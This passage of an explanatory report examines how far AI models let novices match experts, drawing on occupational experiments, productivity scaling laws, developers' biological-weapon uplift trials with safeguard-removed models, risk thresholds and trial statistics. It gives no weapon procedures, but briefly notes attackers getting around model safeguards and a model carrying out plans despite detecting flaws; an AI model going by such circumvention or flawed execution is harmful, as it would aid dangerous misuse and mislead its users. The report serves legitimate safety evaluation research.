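With AI, all three groups planned equally well. The marketers also wrote almost as well as the web analysts, but the technologists scored about half a point lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

Rand reports that planning took 23 minutes with AI instead of 63, and writing took 22 instead of 87. For a company that needs many acceptable articles, the time saved might matter more than a half-point difference in quality.

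Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, explain the difference using interviews with the participants. Bojinov helped run the experiment. Marketers could tell which parts of an AI draft were good and improve the rest. Technologists edited it as if it were technical documentation. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, made articles too short for search engines to rank well and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

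In terms of the accuracy equation from the previous section, these people were discarding right answers. They might have scored higher by submitting the AI's draft unchanged, but the published scores don't include the AI working alone. If the unedited drafts would have scored 4, the wall came from how people used the tool, and telling them not to edit the draft might have removed it.

The comparison is useful because the web analysts had AI too, but the experiment is very small. Of the 78 participants, 12 were web analysts, 26 were marketers and 40 were technologists, and only some of each group had AI. If half of the web analysts had it, the expert average comes from six people. A sample this small can't establish that marketers equal web analysts, although a difference of 0.04 points gives little reason to think they are much worse. Rand has no separate quality scores for the groups without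 AI, so we can't calculate what share of the technologists' gap closed.

### Tools that replace expertise and tools that need it

Economists have an explanation for why the same kind of tool can narrow one gap and widen another. Clancy's *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* divides a job into smaller problems. If AI solves the problems that experts are already good at, it helps them little, and novices catch up. If it solves problems that experts also find hard, everyone benefits, but experts can benefit more because they can combine the tool with their skill at the rest of the job.

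A hypothetical two-part job that succeeds only if both parts go well shows how much this matters. Experts get each part within their expertise right 90% of the time, and novices get each part right 30% of the time. AI gets any part it can do right 90% of the time. The job's success rate is the product of the rates for its two parts.

| What AI can do | Novices, without and with AI | Experts, without and with AI | Experts' lead, without and with AI |
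|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts, which experts already do well | 9%, 81% | 81%, 81% | 72 points, 0 |
| One part, which experts already do well | 9%, 27% | 81%, 81% | 72 points, 54 |
| One part, which experts get right only 30% of the time | 9%, 27% | 27%, 81% | 18 points, 54 |

In the last row, novices with AI do as well as experts did without it, so AI has closed 100% of the original gap. But when experts also have AI, their lead over novices with AI is three times the original gap. A forecaster could report either result, which is another reason to specify whether the experts have AI.

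Clancy's evidence comes from older technologies. From 1972, American satellites provided cheap photographs that helped mining companies find gold. Nagaraj found that established companies discovered more gold wherever the photographs became available. Newer companies benefited too, except where regulations and legal problems made exploration most expensive, since the photographs didn't help them get permits.

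Drug companies had a similar experience with studies that link genes to diseases. Tranchero found that about 85% of these links did not hold up in later studies. Companies that had published research on a gene tended to avoid the false leads, while others filed patents on them. Kao found the opposite effect for companies that probably had private data on which genes mattered in a cancer. They responded only about 40% as strongly to newly published links, because they already had the information. These cases concern companies and maps rather than people and chatbots, but they are useful because the researchers could observe real discoveries, patents and clinical trials over many years.

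The argument fits the occupational experiments well. GPT-3 replaced the programmers' knowledge of code, so the non-programmers only had to compare two pictures. GPT-4 could write most of the code for the football model, but someone still had to decide what the model was for. At IG, the AI wrote the draft and people had to judge marketing copy. A useful first step in forecasting is to list what the expert does, cross off what the model can do, and ask how well a novice would do the rest.

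The gaps between workers can widen or narrow as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which better AI can first increase inequality between workers and then reduce it, or the reverse, depending on how their skills are related.

### Know-how that experts can't explain

Part of the remaining gap may be tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and struggle to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Candelon and Bojinov think the technologists at IG lacked this knowledge, because writing a good article depends on many small judgements about tone and audience. If nobody has written such knowledge down, a model may not have learned it, and a novice can't look it up.

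Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could recover this knowledge from examples of what experts do. They used real online conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a maths mistake, each paired with the novice tutor's original reply and an expert's alternative. They gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps.

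Then 456 people who had never tutored maths each wrote replies to five mistakes. One group first read GPT-4o's steps, a second read a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and a third saw only examples. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was.

People who saw only examples scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview-based method reduced this gap to 0.43 points. Novices given the steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations scored 0.09 points above the experts. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the interview-based method, so the experts seem to have done something in the conversations that neither they nor GPT-4o alone had put into words.

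Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show the novices equalled the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 points above the experts to 0.61 below, and a shortfall of 0.61 would leave most of the original gap open. The advantage over the interview method was clear only for caring. GPT-4o's steps included acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, so they may partly have taught novices how to score well. The experiment did not measure whether pupils learned more.

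These novices also had no model to consult while they wrote. They had read a set of instructions, so the experiment is closer to a short training course than to AI assistance. Still, it is evidence against treating tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier. A model can probably recover some of it wherever experts leave a record of their decisions, as tutors do in a chat. There is less reason to expect this for skills that leave no written record, such as a surgeon's sense of touch.

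### A starting estimate for each kind of gap

Cruces and colleagues cite eight studies in which weaker or less experienced workers gained more from AI and four in which stronger ones did. As a starting point for forecasts, that count suggests about a two-in-three chance that AI will narrow the gap between colleagues in the same job. The chance is higher, perhaps 80%, when people have a set task and someone grades the result, and close to even when they have to choose their own problems and act on the advice. These figures are rough because the studies are not a random sample.

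When everyone has access to AI, it closes an estimated three-quarters or so of the gap between education groups on general office work. This estimate comes from a single experiment with one 20-minute task, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly all.

In estimating how much of the gap AI closes in an occupation, the job title matters less than whether the novice can recognise good work. When novices can, AI is likely to close 60% to 100% of the gap. The non-programmers and IG's marketers roughly matched the experts, while the consultants fell 12 to 14 points short on coding and statistics, so the chance of a match is about even. IG's technologists count as able to recognise good work when planning an article, which follows a template, but not when writing one.

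When novices can't recognise good work, a reasonable guess is that AI closes 20% to 60% of the gap with experts. The consultants closed 40% of it on the prediction task, and the technologists stayed behind on writing. Neither group matched the experts, but two cases are far too few to rule that out, and around a 20% chance that novices match experts seems fair. Anand and Idan wrote in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (May 2026) that little was known about how AI's effects on productivity vary between users, which is a good reason to keep all these ranges wide.

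None of the estimates suits a task that the model can finish by itself, such as a question from the Virology Capabilities Test, because a novice can submit the model's answer without being able to tell whether it is right. For such a task, the model's score and the novice's willingness to accept its answers are better starting points for a forecast than the skill gap between two occupations.

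## Can results with today's models be extrapolated to stronger ones?

A trial with human participants takes months to run, analyse and publish, and AI developers release new models in that time. Active Site ran its laboratory trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues published their biology study the same month. Their novices used Claude Opus 4, among other models, and Anthropic had tested at least six newer models by June 2026.

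Estimating what novices can do with a current model therefore means extrapolating from an older result. This requires knowing how much better the new model is and how much of that improvement shows up in its users' work. Developers can measure the model's improvement in days by testing it alone. The effect on users is harder to estimate because, as the accuracy equation showed, people may accept more or fewer of a stronger model's answers. Researchers have studied this effect by giving different people different models for the same task, and by repeating a trial with each new model.

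### A scaling law for translators

Language models get better at predicting text as developers use more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) looked for a similar curve in the work of people who use the models. In the experiment, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one passage without AI, then five more with one of 13 models or with none. Experienced translators graded the results from 0 to 7, and high grades earned a bonus.

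Translators without AI took an average of 601 seconds per passage, compared with 414 seconds for those with a model. The more compute had gone into the model, the more time it saved:

$$\text{extra seconds saved} = 51 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{compute of new model}}{\text{compute of old model}}\right)$$

Each tenfold increase in compute saved another 51 seconds, about 12% of the average time with a model, and raised the average grade by 0.25 points.

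The formula predicts that a model with 100 times as much compute would save these translators a further 102 seconds, or about 25%, since the logarithm of 100 is 2. The slope has a standard error of 15.7 seconds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 163 seconds, or 10% to 39%.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope and assumes that the straight line continues. The 13 models spanned little more than a hundredfold range of compute, and the forecast extends the line by almost as much again. The line can't continue forever, since eight or nine more tenfold increases would bring the predicted translation time below zero. Merali also fitted a curve in which each tenfold increase cuts the time by a constant percentage. On that curve, the same hundredfold increase saves about 17% instead of 25%, and neither version clearly fits the data better.

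The results also differed by skill. Merali split the translators into a slower and a faster half based on their time on the first passage. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved about 90 seconds per passage and the faster half saved about 21 seconds. If this pattern held for stronger models, each further tenfold increase would narrow the gap between the halves by about 69 seconds per passage (95% confidence interval 12 to 127).

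This is the most direct evidence that a gap between workers shrinks as models improve, but the gap is in speed, and the workers were professionals, most with at least three years of experience. Someone who can't read Arabic would also finish much faster with a better model, but the experiment can't show whether they would notice a bad translation.

### Better models without better work

A year later, Merali repeated the experiment in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing a test of two products and correcting a junior colleague's report. Each participant worked with one of 13 models or without one. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7.

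Extrapolating from the translators' results would have overestimated the gains in these professions. A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by only about 6% (95% confidence interval from 16% faster to 6% slower). Merali also reports that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, which is statistically clearer. But that analysis treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so the 8% partly reflects the benefit of having any model.

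The results for quality were more surprising. On the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, graders also marked the models' own answers. The models' scores rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.35 with a model, whichever model they had.

Participants improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. A participant with one of the best models could usually have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged, yet the average participant fell short of the required grade.

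The flat trend is less certain than it looks. Users' grades changed by an estimated −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.27. The interval just includes the 0.25 points that translators gained, so users may have benefited somewhat from stronger models. The evidence that users improved less than the models did is better, because chance would not easily produce such a large difference between the two trends.

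A forecaster can combine this with ChatBench, where the gap between users of GPT-4o and users of the smaller Llama model was between a fifth and just over a third of the gap between the models themselves. Merali's second experiment is consistent with a share anywhere from zero to about half. Agarwal and colleagues' untested prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol implies about two-thirds.

A reasonable starting estimate is that users' scores rise by about a third as much as the model's, with a plausible range from nothing to two-thirds. If a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor, its users might score 5 points higher. People who copy the model's answers would gain nearly the full 15 points.

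Small changes in assumptions add up quickly over longer periods. Merali applied the same economic method to the two experiments to forecast how much AI would raise American productivity over a decade, and got 6.9% from the first and about 20% from the second. The second experiment did not compare more and less skilled workers, so the finding that weaker workers gain more from stronger models is still based on the translators alone.

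### Repeating a trial with each new model

Merali gave people different models at the same time. AI developers can also repeat a trial with each new model, which in principle would show directly how assisted performance changes. Anthropic has published the most useful examples. It explains in its account of its biological risk research that it compares the model with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative for people to use.

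In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies' safety testing, *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), two groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as novices, but the survey lists only the two companies that supplied them and doesn't describe their training. The survey lists no comparable trials for six other major developers.

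*Primers • Claude 4*, an online guide to the model, reports that people with the internet alone scored an average of 25% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, which gives the ratio of 2.53 mentioned earlier. Each average has a margin of 13 points. Moving both to the edges of their margins would give ratios from 1.3 to 6.3, so a later trial could produce a very different ratio even if the model had not changed.

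Anthropic's later trials used a different task and different people. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure.

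Biologists with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than those with only the internet. Those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. In a previous trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 made 5.6. The oldest of the three models came second, which probably has more to do with the trials than the models. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, the other two groups had three, and each group had only 10 to 12 people.

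Before the trial, Anthropic decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. The average fell by 2.3 failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and a forecaster who looked only at that improvement might have expected the next major model to come close to 1.8. Measured from Opus 4.5, the average fell by only 1.3 over two models, which would have suggested a longer wait. Neither forecast can be checked against the next major model, Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic's published tests of it don't include the protocol trial.

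| Model | People with the model | Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8–10, described as novices | Acquisition plan, up to two days | 8–10 with internet only | 63%, compared with 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 biologists with doctorates | Virology protocol, 16 hours over four days | 11 with internet only | 5.6 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 biologists with doctorates | Virology protocol, 16 hours over three days | 6 with internet only | 6.6 critical failures |
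| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with doctorates | Virology protocol, 16 hours over three days | Same 6 people | 4.3 critical failures |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 biologists with doctorates, each with an AI specialist | Crop-disease strategy, 16 hours | None without AI | Generalists took the top two places |

A trend line through this table would be misleading, because only the first row may describe novices and its percentages can't be converted into critical failures. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is the cleanest, because both groups had the same task, time limit and comparison group.

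Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol on its own five times, using software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those written by biologists with the model's help. The groups are too small to show which did better, but there is no sign that the biologists, who had doctorates, improved on the model's work.

Scores for the models alone don't form a clear trend either. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, Mythos Preview 57% and Mythos 5 56%. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned marks. Relying on either result would have led a forecaster to conclude that progress had stopped, although experts who tried Mythos 5 considered it the strongest model they had tested.

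### Generalists and specialists with Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was also part of a small experiment on whether expertise still matters when everyone has a strong model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a person skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, and independent experts graded the results. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and the other three specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease in question.

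Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days (72.5 on average) to produce the same work. Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 removed the specialists' advantage.

If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck alone:

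$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The result is still some evidence against a large specialist advantage. If a specialist team beat a generalist team two times out of three, generalists would take the top two places about 8% of the time under a simple ranking model. That is far too often to rule out an advantage of this size, and a smaller one would be even harder to detect.

No team worked without AI, so the experiment didn't measure how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it. The model may have closed a large gap, or there may have been little gap on this task. A generalist team could also have won because it had the better AI specialist. The time saved is the graders' estimate, and nobody tested whether any of the strategies would protect a crop.

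The experiment comes closer than most to comparing assisted novices with assisted experts, but the generalists were not novices. A microbiologist with a doctorate knows how to read a study of an unfamiliar plant disease and can probably tell when a proposed experiment makes no sense. At most, the experiment suggests that a strong model can replace the last part of a scientist's training, the years spent on one speciality. It is very weak evidence that the model can replace the earlier training.

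### How results become decisions

Developers run these trials partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8 on the ratio of people's scores with the model to scores without it. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that Anthropic considered the measured ratio of 2.53 close enough to the limit to matter. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic as saying that it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk.

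If the limit is on the ratio of scores with the model to scores with only the internet, better-prepared participants can make the same model look safer. Had people with only the internet scored 36% or more, even a perfect score with the model could not have raised the ratio to 2.8.

Anthropic now uses two broader thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 (CB stands for chemical and biological). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This group includes biology graduates as well as novices, such as engineers who have never studied biology.

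Anthropic's definition of CB-2, which concerns new types of weapon, changed between two system cards. In April 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already applied to many models, because they make such teams more productive. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. An April forecast of the probability that the next model would reach CB-2 was therefore about a different event from the one Anthropic assessed in June.

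Some of the evidence has numerical thresholds. Experts rated how much Mythos Preview would help on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and that ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts would suggest CB-2. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

Anthropic doesn't base the decision on the targets alone, though. Biologists with Mythos Preview missed the target in the protocol trial by a wide margin, but Anthropic still applied the CB-1 protections. For Mythos 5, it explains that it would assume a model this capable had reached CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence against it. Missing the target in one trial does little to change that assumption.

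The decision on CB-2 was much closer. Anthropic considered the crop-disease experiment the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold. But the model rarely produced new ideas that reviewers found convincing, and it tended to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version it released to the public.

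To predict a threshold decision, a forecaster therefore has to predict the trial's score, how the developer will weigh it against everything else it knows, and whether the threshold will still mean the same thing.

### Who gains first?

Most of Anthropic's recent trials used people with doctorates. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the right choice because trained people will benefit from a new model before novices do. Trained people know what to ask, notice wrong answers, and may need help with only one or two steps. If they do benefit first, a trial with novices gives a late warning, because trained people will have had dangerous help for some time before novices succeed.

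Some evidence suggests that AI models help experts more than novices. In a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in January 2024, access to the model raised the accuracy of 50 biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points out of 10 and that of 50 students by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found it more useful to people with more expertise. Anthropic's system card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the model gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop weapons, but Anthropic was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had the expertise.

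Past attacks also support focusing on trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher.

People who would rather focus on novices reply that novices have the most to gain and that there are far more of them. As a rough calculation, suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. That rate gives 300 people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk.

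The calculation assumes that novices have some chance of success with the model's help. If they have none, multiplying by 300 makes no difference, but if they have even a small chance, their numbers could matter more than any other factor. The calculation also assumes that trained people are no more likely than novices to want to attack, or to be recruited by a group that does.

People who disagree about whether novices or trained people gain more from AI can both be right, because those who improve most aren't always the first to succeed. In a hypothetical task that requires a score of 80, a trained person might score 75 alone and 85 with a model, while a novice goes from 10 to 60. The novice gains five times as much but still can't do the task, even with the model, while the trained person can. If a later model raises the novice's score to 80, a trial that tested only novices would detect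 the danger then, having missed it with the earlier model.

Experts who tested Mythos Preview also reported that it helped most where the user knew least, as the people who focus on novices would expect. One expert warned that this could be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting mistakes in subjects they don't know.

Whether trained people succeed before novices probably depends on the task. Novices hardly lag on questions that the model can answer by itself. With AI, they scored higher than unaided virologists on the VCT, which they could do by copying the model's good answers. On a long project, where someone has to notice a bad plan and recover from mistakes, trained people are likely to succeed first. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of scientific expertise, along with skill in using models.

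Trials with trained people are a useful early sign of how novices will do on long tasks. If biologists with doctorates using a model still write protocols with four critical failures, novices using the same model are very unlikely to write a sound one. If the biologists succeed, novices may eventually succeed too, but none of these trials shows how long that would take. To measure the delay, researchers would have to give both groups the same task with several successive models.

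## How is a forecast about assisted novices written, tested and scored?

The claim "AI will let amateurs match professionals" is hard to prove wrong, because whoever makes it can decide afterwards who was an amateur and what counted as a match. Even a careful claim can change meaning, as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold did between April and June 2026. To avoid this, forecasters agree on resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, before anyone knows the result.

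### Turning a claim into a question

The forecast's criteria have to specify the task, the novices, the model and its date, the time allowed, any training in using the model, the expert baseline and the measure of performance. They also have to set a margin, which is how far below the experts the novices can score and still count as matching them.

Novices differ in their skill with AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One thought that someone who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse users' current performance with a model and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a company deciding whether to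 release a model may care more about later performance.

Forecasters also need to separate the result of a trial from the chance that anyone runs it. Someone who gives a 5% chance that "a trial will show a match by the end of 2027" may expect novices to fall short of experts, or may just expect no trial. The invented question below is void if nobody runs a trial, so the forecast is only about the result.

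| Part of the question | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Question | Will novices with a leading AI model match virologists without AI at troubleshooting virology experiments? |
| Task | 40 new, unpublished questions in the format of the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Novices | At least 65 adults who have studied no biology since school, fail a short screening test and use a chatbot every week |
| Model | The public model with the highest published VCT score on 1 March 2027, in one fixed version with its normal safeguards |
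| Training | Two hours of practice with the model on other subjects |
| Time | Up to 30 minutes per question for novices and virologists |
| Expert baseline | At least 65 working virologists with doctorates, who can search the web but not use AI, with the same pay and bonuses as the novices |
| Measure and margin | Average percentage of questions answered entirely correctly, with a margin of 5 points |
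| Yes | The whole 95% confidence interval for the novices' average minus the virologists' average is above −5 points |
| No | The whole interval is below −5 points |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes −5 points |
| Void | No trial that meets these conditions reports by 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | A named person with no part in the trial and no forecast of their own |

A forecaster would divide 100% probability among yes, no and inconclusive. A yes would not show how well virologists perform when they also have AI. Forecasting that would require a separate question and a third group of participants.

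Naming a particular trial is safer than waiting for whatever is published. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not expected to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee said that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, which would make a question like this one impossible to settle.

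Developers could also publish their own forecasts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. It also requires them to state which results would have changed their conclusion about risk, and gives full credit only if they disclose whether they committed to this interpretation in advance.

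### Why finding no significant difference doesn't show a match

Researchers usually test whether two groups differ. If the difference is small enough for chance to explain, they report no significant difference. People often take this to mean that the groups are equal, as the researchers did with the BCG consultants' coding scores.

A small trial will rarely find a significant difference between assisted novices and experts, even when the groups are far apart. If "no significant difference" counted as a match, researchers could make a match likely just by testing very few people.

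A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring researchers to show that any shortfall in the novices' success rate is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the novices' success rate minus the experts', and the novices pass if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin.

Suppose that 400 assisted novices and 400 experts each attempt one task, and that 58% of the novices and 60% of the experts succeed. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects the difference, is

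$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference of −2 points, from −8.8 to +4.8. With a margin of 10 points, the novices pass. The table compares this trial with three other invented ones.

| People per group | Novices, experts | Difference and 95% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior with a 10-point margin? |
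|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50%, 70% | −20 (−62 to +22) | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 58%, 60% | −2 (−11.6 to +7.6) | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 58%, 60% | −2 (−8.8 to +4.8) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 56%, 60% | −4 (−7.1 to −0.9) | Yes | Yes |

In the smallest trial, the difference between novices and experts is not significant, even though the novices might be 62 points worse. In the largest trial, the novices are clearly worse but still pass, because the gap is too small to matter by the standard chosen in advance.

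A generous margin can make the test meaningless. In the 2026 biology study, virologists outscored unaided novices by about 17 points on the VCT. With a margin of 20 points, novices could "match" virologists without using AI. The 5-point margin in the example question requires novices to close at least 71% of a gap that size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state in their paper's abstract whether they are testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, which makes it harder to change the aim after seeing the data.

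### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it. Tripling the success rate would matter a great deal, but a trial needs many people to detect it reliably. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

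The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a limit of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which raises the number of people needed to about 233 per group. It also warns that testing whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. This applies to claims that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, since testing them means testing whether AI helps novices more.

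With ten people in each group, the trial would be almost useless for this purpose. Even if nobody succeeded without AI, at least five of the ten people with AI would have to succeed for a standard two-sided test to give a significant result. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 15%, the trial would have less than a 1% chance of detecting the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5%, AI would have to raise the rate to about 70%.

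Small trials have more statistical power when each person gets a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Even then, a trial with ten people per group has 80% power only for an effect of at least about 1.25 standard deviations, roughly the gain that AI gave less educated participants in Argentina. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. Having each person answer dozens of questions provides more data, but a different ten people might still use the model quite differently.

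The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. By the formula above, a trial of the median size, with 55 people in each group, would have about a 43% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 15%. Even with 153 people, the laboratory trial in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, left a wide range of effects possible.

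*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes or no from them. It recommends describing how AI changes what people do. This suits a ten-person trial, which can reveal confusing instructions or a step where everyone gets stuck. But a description can't settle a forecast, and developers do sometimes set numerical limits, as Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4.

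The non-inferiority test in the example question requires 65 people per group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the groups are truly equal, about 63 per group give an 80% chance of a yes. If the novices were really 2 points worse, the trial would need about 174 per group for the same chance. Finding that many virologists would be expensive. One interviewee had studied law students instead of practising lawyers because lawyers' time cost too much.

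### Keeping the comparison fair

Even a large trial can give the wrong answer if, for instance, the experts are rushed or bored, because novices will then seem to match them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report how many experts took part, their qualifications, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe how they motivated the experts and how much time the experts actually spent. The example question gives both groups the same time and bonuses, because reporting an unfair comparison doesn't make it fair. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that researchers should record active time, idle time and revisions to check whether one group tried harder.

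People working without AI are becoming harder to find, since search engines now include AI answers. Researchers can ban those answers and measure the effect of AI as a whole, or allow them and measure what a chatbot adds to ordinary search. Either measurement can be useful, but whoever writes the forecast question has to specify which one they mean.

A ban is also hard to enforce. One interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial can't easily get the drug on their own, whereas people in an AI trial can open a chatbot. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and offering an amnesty afterwards to those who admit to cheating. Hong and colleagues used both kinds of blocking. Bonuses make the problem worse because they reward cheating as well as effort.

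Removing participants who cheated can bias the result, since they may differ from everyone else in ability or determination. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends keeping everyone in their original group for the main analysis and running a second analysis to estimate the effect on people who followed the rules.

Participants may also find the answers online, in which case the trial measures their ability to search. New questions are the best protection. Researchers can also record the pages people visit and decide beforehand what to do if someone finds an answer. The answers may also be in the model's training data, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit only to developers who say whether they checked for this. Some interviewees wanted research groups to share a library of standard tasks, which would make trials cheaper and easier to compare. But a task that many groups reuse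 is more likely to leak, so part of the library would have to stay private.

The novices may be unusually able. Most of the 16 studies recruited people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct contact, and people who volunteer for a difficult study of AI are probably not typical. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring subject knowledge and skill with AI before the trial, balancing the groups on both, and reporting how the participants compare with the population they are meant to represent. Researchers should also set the rules for excluding participants before the trial. The 2022 chatbot experiment dropped two participants who had done very well without help, which changed the kind of novice its results apply to.

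Developers can change a model during a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee said the model began refusing more requests after the team had started designing its study, apparently because of an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An agreement with the developer to keep one version available would prevent this. Without such an agreement, researchers can have all participants work over the same period so that an update affects them equally, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product.

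Refusals can affect test results even if the model never changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to get around them and, where relevant, how many questions the model refused. Safeguards should be on if the forecast is about ordinary users, but a forecast about determined attackers may need a version of the model without them, since attackers may find a way around them.

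Graders who know which participants had AI may mark them more kindly or more harshly. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the work and using graders who have no other role in the study, then checking that the graders agree with one another. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's prose, so a task with an objectively checkable result is safer. Participants will also know whether they have AI, and those who do may perform better partly because they expect to. This is a problem for isolating the model's ability, but less of one for forecasting real use, where people have expectations too.

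This advice is mostly untested. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that no one has yet checked whether following its 33 guidelines improves AI trials.

### Collecting forecasts before the result

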